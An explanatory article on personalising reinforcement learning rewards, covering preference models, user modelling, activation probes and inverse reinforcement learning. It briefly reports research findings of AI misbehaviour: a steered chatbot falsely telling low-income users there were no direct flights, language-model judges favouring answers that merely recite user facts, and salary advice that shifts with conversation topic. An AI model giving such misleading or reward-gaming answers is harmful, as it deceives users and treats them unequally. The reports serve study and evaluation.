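# User modelling, preference elicitation and personalised rewards in reinforcement learning

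## Why one reward function does not fit every user

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical scores, and shifts towards the actions that scored highly. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. The policy is the rule the system uses to pick its actions, or its responses if it is a chatbot. Personalisation means fitting these to one individual, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the techniques by whether the tailoring happens during training, while the model is producing its answer, or in a separate model of the user.

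A chess program's reward can be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but nobody can write such a rule for a good explanation of a mortgage. In traditional reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced that reward with the judgements of a human overseer, who picks the better of two short stretches of behaviour. Each judgement is called a preference comparison.

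### How comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Developers first collect comparisons and fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. They then train the policy to produce responses that score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Other stages teach the model to follow instructions or train it on problems with checkable answers. RLHF deals largely with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, where we would expect people to differ.

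The first stage needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward does not change the probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

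In the second stage, training increases the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the ideal outcome in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly the reward affects the model. When β is large, a small difference in reward changes the probabilities a lot.

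### Seventy users who want it short

Suppose 100 users ask the same question and see the same two answers, one short and one long. Seventy prefer the short answer and thirty the long one. If d is the reward gap r(short) - r(long), the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a user prefers the short answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(-d)). The fit is best when this probability equals the observed share, 0.7, so d is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

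If the starting model gives each answer half the time, training with β = 1 yields a policy that gives the short answer 70% of the time. With β = 5 it does so almost 99% of the time, and with still stronger training all 100 users get the short answer, including the 30 who rejected it. Weaker training does not solve this, because the β = 1 policy picks an answer at random with the same probabilities for every user. It matches the user's preference in 58 cases out of 100 on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always giving the short answer matches it in 70. No policy can do better than 70 here without some information about who is asking.

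If 100 identical people each leaned slightly towards short answers and picked them seven times in ten, they would produce the same 70 and 30, and the same 0.85. The Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistency within one person but not for disagreement between people, so the fit treats disagreement as inconsistency. The result is a fair description of the identical people, but it describes nobody among the real seventy and thirty, which is why Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, speak of a "mythical" user. They also point out that more data of the same kind will not separate the groups if the comparisons are anonymous and each person may have given only one, because there are then no sets of choices known to come from the same person to cluster.

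Some disagreements are not worth keeping. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, from signal, meaning disagreement that arises because people must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Studies of human annotators offer evidence about which of the two dominates. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), screened labellers working from shared instructions agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, a rate the paper describes as quite high. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why annotators disagree. It used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses, and excluded the pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in one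 dataset and 24% in the other. Length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements examined by hand, so the short-or-long example is realistic. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%.

In theory, the gap between two responses' rewards should be smaller when annotators disagree about which is better. A 95 to 5 split implies a gap of 2.9, while a 70 to 30 split implies 0.85. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models favoured one response about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even after training on every individual label instead of the majority vote.

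### Hidden context and the Borda count

With many possible responses, the outcome is no longer a plain majority vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to preferences with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a person's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they had, or even the day of the week. A response's Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, is its average probability of winning a comparison against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

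At the best fit, the model's average predicted win rate for each response equals that response's win rate in the data (the version of the theorem that Halpern and colleagues restate makes this explicit). A response's predicted win rate rises with its reward, so the response with the higher average win rate must have the higher reward.

The difference from majority rule appears once there is also a medium-length answer. Suppose 55 users rank the answers short, medium, long, and 45 rank them medium, long, short.

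| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 55% against medium, 55% against long | 55% |
| Medium | 45% against short, 100% against long | 72.5% |
| Long | 45% against short, 0% against medium | 22.5% |

The medium answer gets the highest reward even though a majority prefers the short one to it. If the long answer is removed, the short one gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a tendency to favour broadly acceptable answers, and repeat the long-standing criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. They also show that having many near-copies of one answer in a dataset can shift the rewards of the others.

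The more serious consequence is that a weak preference held by many people can override a strong one held by few, because a comparison records which option a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. When asked whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, most say they would prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80 students each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading an irrelevant paragraph about the grant, and 20 students each gain 20 units. Including the paragraph would produce a net benefit of 320 units, but it would lose the comparison 80 to 20.

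How often this happens depends on the kind of disagreement. The same authors prove that if hidden context scatters people's valuations independently and in the same way for every response, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit under mild conditions. The rankings can differ when some responses divide people and others do not. In general, no method can recover average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. They add that giving less weight to extreme valuations is sometimes desirable, since catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. Even so, another method has a better theoretical worst case than standard RLHF. Gölz and colleagues compared the average satisfaction a method delivers with the best achievable, and found that in the worst case RLHF can fall short by a factor that grows exponentially with how sharply people's choices follow their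 preferences. For an alternative that trains directly on comparisons, without a reward model, the factor grows only linearly.

### Detecting disagreement without knowing who disagrees

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, distributional reward models, which give each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a variance, and training adjusts both to fit the comparisons. A wide spread indicates that a response's value depends on information missing from the model's input. To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers use r², the share of the variation in reward that the visible text accounts for, with hidden context accounting for the rest.

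They tested this on human comparisons in which one set of labels rewarded helpful answers and another rewarded harmless ones. Models trained on a single set had an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. When the two sets were mixed with no indication of which goal each label served, r² fell to 0.53. The spread of scores also helped with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher on 25% of these prompts. Scoring each response by the low end of its range reduced that to 13% in the better of two versions, but lowered accuracy on harmless requests by two percentage points.

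The hidden context in that test was the labelling objective rather than differences between individual users. The method could not have served individual users anyway, because its input is a prompt and a response, with nothing to identify the user. On the short-or-long question, it could at best show that preferences vary widely, which does not help choose an answer for a particular user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, and their own method infers a description of each user from a few of that user's comparisons.

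### Real people and simulated users

Testing whether a personalised system beats a shared one is hard, because only the person it is for can properly judge it. Many studies instead use simulated users, which are programs, usually language models, that play a person with assigned preferences. *MatrAIx* (2026) offers about a million such personas for testing AI systems and digital products.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with 530 real people. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o each participant's demographics, stated values and written wishes for AI behaviour, and had it take that person's place. Overall, simulated users that held their own conversations ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the humans did, while those that only read the humans' conversations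 swapped the top two, which the humans had placed close together. Simulated users predicted individual preferences poorly. They named the person's favourite 32% of the time when they held their own conversations and 40% when they read the human's, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A simulated user can therefore show that a method works as designed, but it is weak evidence that the method satisfies the person it imitates.

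In the human half of the experiment, a chatbot trained on each participant's own earlier ratings scored only 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than one trained on everyone's pooled ratings, though both clearly beat a generic model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may already capture what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. If the thirty users who want long answers also phrase their questions differently, a single reward function can partly serve them by using those differences in the prompt. The case for personal rewards is therefore strongest when the prompt doesn't indicate what the user prefers.

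### From observation to action

Personalisation replaces the reward function r(response) with r(response, user), so the system has to find out what to use as the user input. A prior is the set of probabilities a system assigns to hypotheses about a user before it has any evidence from that user, and a posterior is the set of updated probabilities once it has that evidence.

An assistant has two new users, Ana and Ben. It has no information about either, which is called a cold start, so it starts with a 30% chance that each prefers long answers, based on the earlier hundred users.

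The system first observes how each user reacts to a brief answer. Ana asks "but why?", while Ben says thanks and moves on. The system then updates its estimate of the probability that each user likes long answers, which starts at 30%. If people who like long answers ask such follow-ups four times as often as others, Ana's probability rises to 63%. If Ben's reaction is twice as common among people who like short answers, his falls to 18%. Each stored estimate is a user model with one attribute.

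The system then shows Ana and Ben a short and a long answer to the same question and asks each to choose one. Ana picks the long one and Ben the short one. If people choose in line with their general taste nine times in ten, the probability that the user generally prefers long answers becomes 94% for Ana and 2% for Ben.

The assistant uses these probabilities to score each answer. Suppose the answer of the preferred length earns 1 and the other earns 0. The long answer then has an expected reward of 0.94 for Ana and 0.02 for Ben, so the policy gives Ana the long answer and Ben the short one. A shared reward function would have given the long answer the same score for both users. Real systems need richer scores, which they may compute from a short list of numbers representing the user or as a weighted sum of shared components.

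*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the process as a cycle in which feedback on the response updates the stored preferences. Ana may need those updates. If she asked "but why?" because the topic was hard, rather than because she generally likes long answers, the assistant will keep giving her too much to read until her later reactions lower its estimate of the length she prefers.

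## How a user model is built from conversations and records

The user models for Ana and Ben each held one attribute and one probability. Systems that serve real people usually store more, and in different forms. Here is how four such systems might represent Ana.

| Form | What it might hold about Ana | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed profile | answer length: long | Exact values that software can use directly and Ana can correct | Anything the designer did not make a field for |
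| Sentences | "Ana asks for reasons when an answer is brief" | Circumstances and exceptions | A fixed meaning, since a language model must interpret the sentence at each use |
| Learned vector | 0.8, -1.3, 0.2, ... | Patterns across many users that nobody has named | Readability, for Ana and for the developers |
| Probabilities over user types | 94% likes long answers, 6% likes short ones | Uncertainty, and a rule for updating it | Anyone who fits none of the types |

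Many systems combine these. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024), a survey of the field, covers teaching software that uses Bayesian networks, which link probabilities so that evidence about one skill also changes the estimates for related skills. Reward models often use learned vectors so that one network can score the same answer differently for different people.

### Early user models

Elaine Rich's 1979 paper *User Modeling via Stereotypes* described Grundy, a program that recommended novels. New users described themselves in a few words, some of which triggered a stereotype, a set of traits that tend to go together. One word could fill in many attributes, each with a confidence rating, and later evidence about the individual could override them. Stereotypes ease the cold start, but until the program has that evidence, it treats each person as a typical member of a group.

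Collaborative filtering predicts a person's ratings from the ratings of others with similar tastes, without using descriptions of people. The name comes from Tapestry, a 1992 mail system. GroupLens, a 1994 system for recommending online news articles, started with the user's average rating and adjusted it by how far similar readers' ratings of an article were from their own averages. Suppose Ana's average is 3 out of 5. A reader whose ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with hers rated an article 2 points above their own average, and a reader with a correlation of 0.4 rated it 1 point below theirs. The weighted adjustment is (0.8 × 2 - 0.4 × 1)/(0.8 + 0.4) = 1, so the system predicts that Ana will give the article 4. It needs no information about the article's content or why Ana would like it, but it cannot predict ratings for a user who has not rated anything.

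### The general user model, step by step

Rich had to write her stereotypes by hand. A language model can write attributes as ordinary sentences, so the designer no longer has to decide in advance what the attributes will be about. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build a "general user model", a collection of statements about a person that software infers from whatever that person does on a computer.

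When the user types or clicks, the program first takes a screenshot. A model that can read images then turns it into an observation, a text description of what was on the screen and what the user did. A filter checks the observation against what the system already holds about the user's habits of sharing information. In the paper's example, the filter blocks a professor's bank password.

Next, a language model writes a short explanation of what the observation suggests, followed by a statement about the user. It gives the statement a confidence score from 1 to 10 and a decay score for how quickly it will go out of date. While the first author was writing the paper, the system detected switches between the draft and a recipe video. It then wrote that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6.

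The system then searches for older statements on the same subject. It ranks them by shared words and multiplies each one's relevance by exp(-2 × decay × age in days). A day-old statement keeps 82% of its relevance with a decay of 0.1 and 30% with a decay of 0.6. After a further adjustment to avoid retrieving near-copies, a language model labels each match as identical, similar or unrelated.

In the last step, a language model reads the old and new statements with their evidence and rewrites them. The user had also messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, which produced a second statement with a confidence of 6. The model's revised statement was that the user is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes, with a confidence of 10.

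The language model wrote that 10 directly, without the kind of fixed rule that updated the probability for Ana with each piece of evidence. For comparison, two independent pieces of evidence that would each raise an even chance to 60% raise it to 69% together. The revised statement also makes a broader claim than either of the originals. Revision can also lower confidence when new evidence contradicts an old statement. A statement whose confidence reaches zero stays in the record, but searches leave it out by default.

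### How accurate the statements are

Shaikh and colleagues tested the system on 18 people, most of them from an academic institution. Each person gave the system their last 200 emails and judged 30 statements about themselves, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. Participants marked 76% of the full system's statements as correct, which was not significantly different from the 74% for a version that wrote statements from each email alone, with no retrieval, revision or confidence scores. But when they ranked the versions against each other, they preferred the full system's statements, which won 62% of comparisons, while the other versions won 46% and 42%.

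The full system's clearest advantage was in its confidence scores. The researchers measured these with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence in a statement and its truth (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and a version that revised statements without the search step scored 0.36. However, giving every statement the same confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18, nearly as good as the full system.

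In a second test, five people ran the system on their own screens for five days. They marked 79% of the statements they reviewed as correct, but the Brier score worsened to 0.28. Assigning 79% confidence to every statement would have scored 0.17. Most of the error came from low confidence in true statements, which is safer than high confidence in false ones. In the email test, every statement with the top score was correct. An application could therefore rely on the highest scores, but it should not treat a score of 5 as a 50% chance of being correct.

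One participant in the email test found a wrong statement about their interests, given fairly high confidence, that was based on a phishing email. The email was in the inbox, but the system should not have treated it as evidence about the recipient.

### Stated, recorded and inferred

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) adapted the general user model to conversation histories exported from ChatGPT. Their version separates the user's messages, the facts extracted from them and the conclusions drawn from those facts, and links each conclusion to the messages it came from.

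In one example, a woman asks a chatbot for help with an email requesting sick leave from her manager. She says that she woke up with a fever again and that she can send a client handoff that night. The system records both facts, along with her request for help. It then infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill, and also that she may have an ongoing health problem. She said neither, so the system has to combine her message with general knowledge about workplaces and illness to infer them.

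Recording involves some interpretation, since the system files "woke up with a fever again" under the title "Recurring Fever". Still, separating recording from inference helps to locate errors. If the woman was writing the email for a friend, the record of her request is right, but every inference about her health is wrong. Monteiro and colleagues place the memory features of current chatbots at the recording stage, because these features mainly store facts from earlier conversations. If a system keeps only the final list of attributes, the list does not show whether the user stated "has a health problem" or the system guessed it.

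### Extracting and using attributes from real conversations

Shaikh and colleagues could ask people about themselves, but only 18 people and then five. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied 550 conversations from about 50 real users (47 in the annotated sample) but had no access to the users themselves. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and the researchers treated each IP address as one person. Three hired annotators judged the results of three stages: extracting user attributes, choosing the ones relevant to a new prompt, and using them in an answer.

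In the first stage, a language model read each user's conversations and listed lasting attributes, such as "is a Java developer". The researchers dropped low-confidence attributes and merged duplicates. They repeated this for 30 simulated users from three existing datasets. Annotators then marked 1,983 attributes as making sense, uncertain or wrong. They judged an additional 22% of attributes problematic when the conversations came from real rather than simulated users.

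Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, to sort the 1,225 attributes that annotators had marked uncertain or wrong. It attributed 53.9% to overgeneralisation, in which the system treated one event as a lasting trait, such as recording "is learning French" after a single translation request. Another 20.3% lacked evidence in the conversation. In 16.1%, the system had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user. One person asked for a cover letter for a fictional applicant, and the system inferred that the user had five years of marketing experience. Simulated users are less likely to expose these errors, because their conversations are designed to express an assigned profile, while real people often ask about things that have little to do with who they are.

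A checking step fixed many of these errors. The researchers trained a small classifier on the annotators' decisions and had the language model rewrite the attributes the classifier flagged. In a test on 250 attributes, the average acceptance rate rose from 58% to above 90%. The classifier caught 93% of problematic attributes, though about four in ten of those it flagged were sound. The acceptance rate does not measure how useful the rewritten attributes are, since one such as "once asked for a French translation" is easy to accept but helps little in answering the next question.

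In the second stage, annotators judged whether attributes should affect the answers to 41 new prompts. They classified the attribute as relevant in about 20% of nearly 4,000 attribute-prompt pairs, while five language models did so in 40% to 60%. More than 60% of the attributes the models selected were irrelevant according to most annotators. Selecting attributes by their similarity to the prompt in wording or meaning did even worse.

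Given a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, one small model marked the attribute "is a creative individual" as relevant because the answer could mention creative processes. After training on the annotators' decisions, it rejected the attribute on the grounds that the facts would be the same for anyone. Across the test pairs, the share of its selections that the annotators agreed with rose from 27% to 61%, but the share of relevant attributes it found fell from 94% to 67%.

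In the third stage, the models wrote one answer using only the attributes that most annotators had considered relevant, and one without them. The annotators compared the two on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference. They rated the personalised answer equal to or worse than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. The average rating was 3.18, so personalisation helped slightly overall, but it made answers worse for some of the open models.

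Language models that judged the same pairs gave higher average ratings, between 3.41 and 4.02. Several gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a user attribute, such as by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning", although the annotators rated these no differently from other answers. A developer who relies on such judges could therefore train a chatbot to recite facts about its users without improving its answers.

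All of these figures depend on three annotators who agreed only modestly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.31 for extracted attributes, 0.43 for relevance and 0.31 for the final answers. The models' overselection is too large and consistent to be explained by this disagreement, and the models agreed with one another (0.60) much more than with the annotators (0.30). The third-stage results are less certain because the annotators were guessing what would suit a stranger, and the user might have chosen differently. Still, the small average benefit is consistent with the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which people rated chatbots for themselves and personal training added little to pooled training.

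### User models inside the language model

A chatbot can adapt to a user without storing a profile. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a language model may answer in euros. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* to show how an assumption about the user can shape an answer without being stated in it.

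Researchers look for such assumptions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something, such as the user's age, from those numbers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on an open chatbot, Llama-2-Chat, to predict age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The training conversations came from simulated users with assigned attributes. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

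Chen and colleagues then showed the probes' predictions to 19 real people as they chatted. After six turns, the predictions of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Always predicting "adult woman with a degree" would have averaged at least 82%, because all 19 had degrees, 11 were women and at least 17 fell in the "adult" age group.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, also found that a classifier scored 92% to 98% on the data behind the original scores using only short sequences of characters or words from the conversation, and none of the chatbot's activations. The simulated users had instructions to reveal the attribute, so their wording was enough to identify it. The original probe scores therefore do not show whether the chatbot forms an estimate of the user.

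Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change. Chen and colleagues shifted them in the direction that their probes associated with an attribute. Given pairs of answers to 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings 93% to 100% of the time. The chatbot had suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were none. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, later reported similar directions in several open chatbots. In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* identified individual neurons involved when a model guessed a user's gender from an interest in lifting weights.

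These edits show that the directions can affect answers, but not that ordinary conversations activate them. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* by starting from natural text, consisting of about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts designed to get round safety rules. After each one, they asked the language model multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded the probability it gave each answer. These probabilities are the model's estimate of the user, which may be wrong.

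The method then compresses the activations, h, into a vector of 128 numbers, v = Ah. It adds Bv to the activations of a second copy of the model, which is given the questions but not the conversation. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives nearly the same probabilities as the first. Since the vector is the second copy's only source of information about the conversation, it has to contain the estimate of the user.

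In Llama-3.1-8B, one of three small models tested, editing this vector changed the model's answers about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for editing the full activations and 13% for random edits. The edits also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so they were not very precise. Some edits affected behaviour beyond these questions, including how readily the model refused requests.

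Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on prompts with planted cues about the user, as many earlier studies had done. These probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts (where 1 is perfect) but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, compared with about 0.7 for probes trained on natural conversations. A probe that works on cues like "Hi! I'm a retired teacher" may therefore miss what the model infers from ordinary conversation. When the researchers averaged the vectors over all the conversations, the result decoded as a male, European, middle-income user with no political leaning, a little like one of Rich's stereotypes, although most of those guesses had low confidence.

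Those scores measure how well a probe recovers the model's estimate, but the estimate may be wrong. Choi and colleagues measured both the recovery and the accuracy of estimates on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had reported their demographics. They trained a second language model to read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and answer questions about the user. On gender, its answers matched what the chatbot assumed in its own writing 73% of the time and what participants had reported 61% of the time. When asked directly, the chatbot was right 56% of the time. Irrelevant details can also affect these estimates. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that a user's socioeconomic status shifted models' internal estimates of that user's expertise.

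Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested how much a model can work out about a user from one real conversation. They asked Kimi K2.6 to guess seven user attributes from PRISM conversations. It did better than always naming the largest group on only two, gender and English proficiency. Probes on two much smaller models usually beat such simple guessing, but their scores were low.

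The researchers also added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of real conversations and recorded three models' advice. Where demographic groups received significantly different salary recommendations, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged about $360. Recommendations in individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. A chatbot may therefore recommend different salaries to two people because one has been discussing a job search and the other a holiday, even if it hasn't accurately estimated who either of them is.

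## Inferring preferences from choices and behaviour

Suppose an assistant's records show that Ana takes the bus to work. The assistant can predict tomorrow's commute from these records, but it can't plan a trip for her in a city with trains, because she might take the bus to save money or for some other reason. To plan the trip, it needs to infer her reward function from her behaviour.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning normally starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised all the reward functions that would make it so. There are usually a great many, and they always include a reward of zero for everything, since no action is then better than another. Ng and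 Russell therefore suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

The approach can work on a very large scale with real people. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using those preferences to recommend routes improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

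### The noisy-choice formula

People do not always pick the option they like best, so most later methods assume that they only tend to:

P(a) is proportional to exp(β × r(a))

Here r(a) is the reward of option a, and dividing by the total for all available options makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how consistently the person picks options with higher rewards. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always choose the one with the highest reward. (This is different from the β in the earlier formula for training a chatbot, which is a setting that developers choose.) With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

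Suppose a user cares about either cheapness or speed, and the assistant considers the two equally likely.

| What the user values | Reward of bus | Reward of taxi | Chance of taking the bus (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapness | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Speed | 0 | 2 | 12% |

A bus ride is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely from someone who values cheapness as from someone who doesn't. One ride raises the probability of "cheapness" from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. With β = 0.1, the first ride would raise it only to 0.55, because the user's choices would be nearly random. We cannot infer β and the size of the rewards separately from choices alone, because the choices depend only on their product. Someone with β = 2 and rewards of 1 and 0 behaves the same as someone with β = 1 and rewards of 2 and 0.

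Economists arrived at the same formula from a different assumption. As Rawat and Rust explain, they assume that the person always picks the best option but takes into account things the observer cannot see, such as a heavy bag. The two assumptions can still lead an assistant to give different advice. If a user who normally takes the bus takes a taxi one day, an assistant that treats this as a mistake might try to talk them out of it, even though they had a good reason.

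People take many actions mainly for what they lead to, which creates another ambiguity. A reward for arriving at work explains every bus trip Ana has made, but so does a reward for boarding the bus. If the bus stopped going to her work, she would stop taking it under the first reward but continue under the second. Rawat and Rust show that, without further restrictions, a family of reward functions fits the same behaviour and can make different predictions once actions have different consequences. Observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant, but only if the system already knows how the person turns preferences into choices.

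### When the assistant is wrong about the choice

If there were no taxis on either day, both kinds of user would have taken the bus, so the rides are no evidence of what this user prefers and the probability of "cheapness" should stay at 0.5. An assistant that assumes a taxi was available still raises it to 0.98.

It could instead start with, say, a 20% chance that the user lives somewhere without taxis. The probability of "cheapness" then rises to 0.80 after two bus rides but falls back to 0.68 after ten. Even someone who values cheapness would probably have taken a taxi by then, so an unbroken run of bus rides starts to suggest that there are no taxis.

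*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets many kinds of behaviour as choices from a set of options. For example, someone who pushes a robot away could have left it alone, and someone who switches it off could have let it continue. A system can then learn from all these behaviours with one formula, but each time it has to know what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that errors about the options differ greatly in their effects, and that in the worst case the robot learns the opposite of the true reward. Suppose Ben values speed and takes the bus because his only other option is walking, which is slower. An assistant that wrongly thinks he turned down a taxi concludes that he doesn't mind slow journeys.

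The assistant can also infer the wrong preference from a person's choices. A user might value speed but fear taxis so much that, despite the time saved, a taxi is worth 2 less to them than the bus. They take the bus 88% of the time, exactly like someone who values cheapness. More rides only make the assistant more confident that the user values cheapness, and on a trip without taxis it will book a slow coach instead of a fast train.

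*Human irrationality* (2021) compared these effects in simulations. When the robot knew what kind of irrationality to expect, irrational behaviour sometimes made rewards harder to infer and sometimes easier. Wrongly assuming the noisy-choice formula harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted simulated person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. The robot assumes they saw both, so it underestimates the larger reward.

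### Preferences or irrationality?

The user who is afraid of taxis illustrates a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which includes all the person's biases, turns preferences into behaviour, so the observed behaviour is p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

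Here are four explanations of someone who takes the bus every day.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the bus whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | -1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
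| Avoids taxis out of fear but otherwise pursues the person's goals | Higher for faster journeys |

All four predict the same rides, but they call for very different help. An assistant that accepted the third would try to stop the person from doing anything they normally do. Further observation cannot show which of the four is correct, because the proof already assumes that the assistant knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

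One response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the first three in the table add almost nothing to a bare description of that behaviour, so they are close to the simplest possible.

The paper then argues that a sensible explanation is longer because it must also separate biases from preferences. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. We would call that a bias, but would call paying more for better chocolate a preference, and we can't tell the two apart from the purchases alone.

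This step, which the paper presents as a conjecture, is the weaker part of the argument. If desires and biases actually produce the behaviour, a sensible explanation may be the shortest way to reproduce it, even if that explanation is complicated.

Even then, simplicity would not rule out the sensible explanation's mirror image, in which both the reward function and the planner are reversed. In the noisy-choice formula, this means changing the signs of both β and r, which leaves their product unchanged. For example, someone who likes the bus and usually picks what they like becomes someone who dislikes the bus and usually picks what they dislike. If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability, a mirror image three bits longer is still an eighth as likely as the original.

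### What modest assumptions can achieve

Assuming that β is positive rules out the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption "normative" because it concerns what counts as roughly rational behaviour and cannot come from observation alone. They do not consider the problem hopeless. People routinely judge one another's motives and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

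An assistant's assumptions about people will never be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in them affect the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small bias chosen by an adversary can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error. They checked their conclusions on control tasks with simulated and human data.

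The bus example shows why some errors are tolerable. If the user's β is 0.5 and the assistant assumes 1, its estimate moves to 0.88 after the first ride when it should move to 0.73. The assistant is overconfident, but its estimate still moves in the right direction. Leaving out the user's fear of taxis is worse, because every ride moves the estimate towards the wrong answer.

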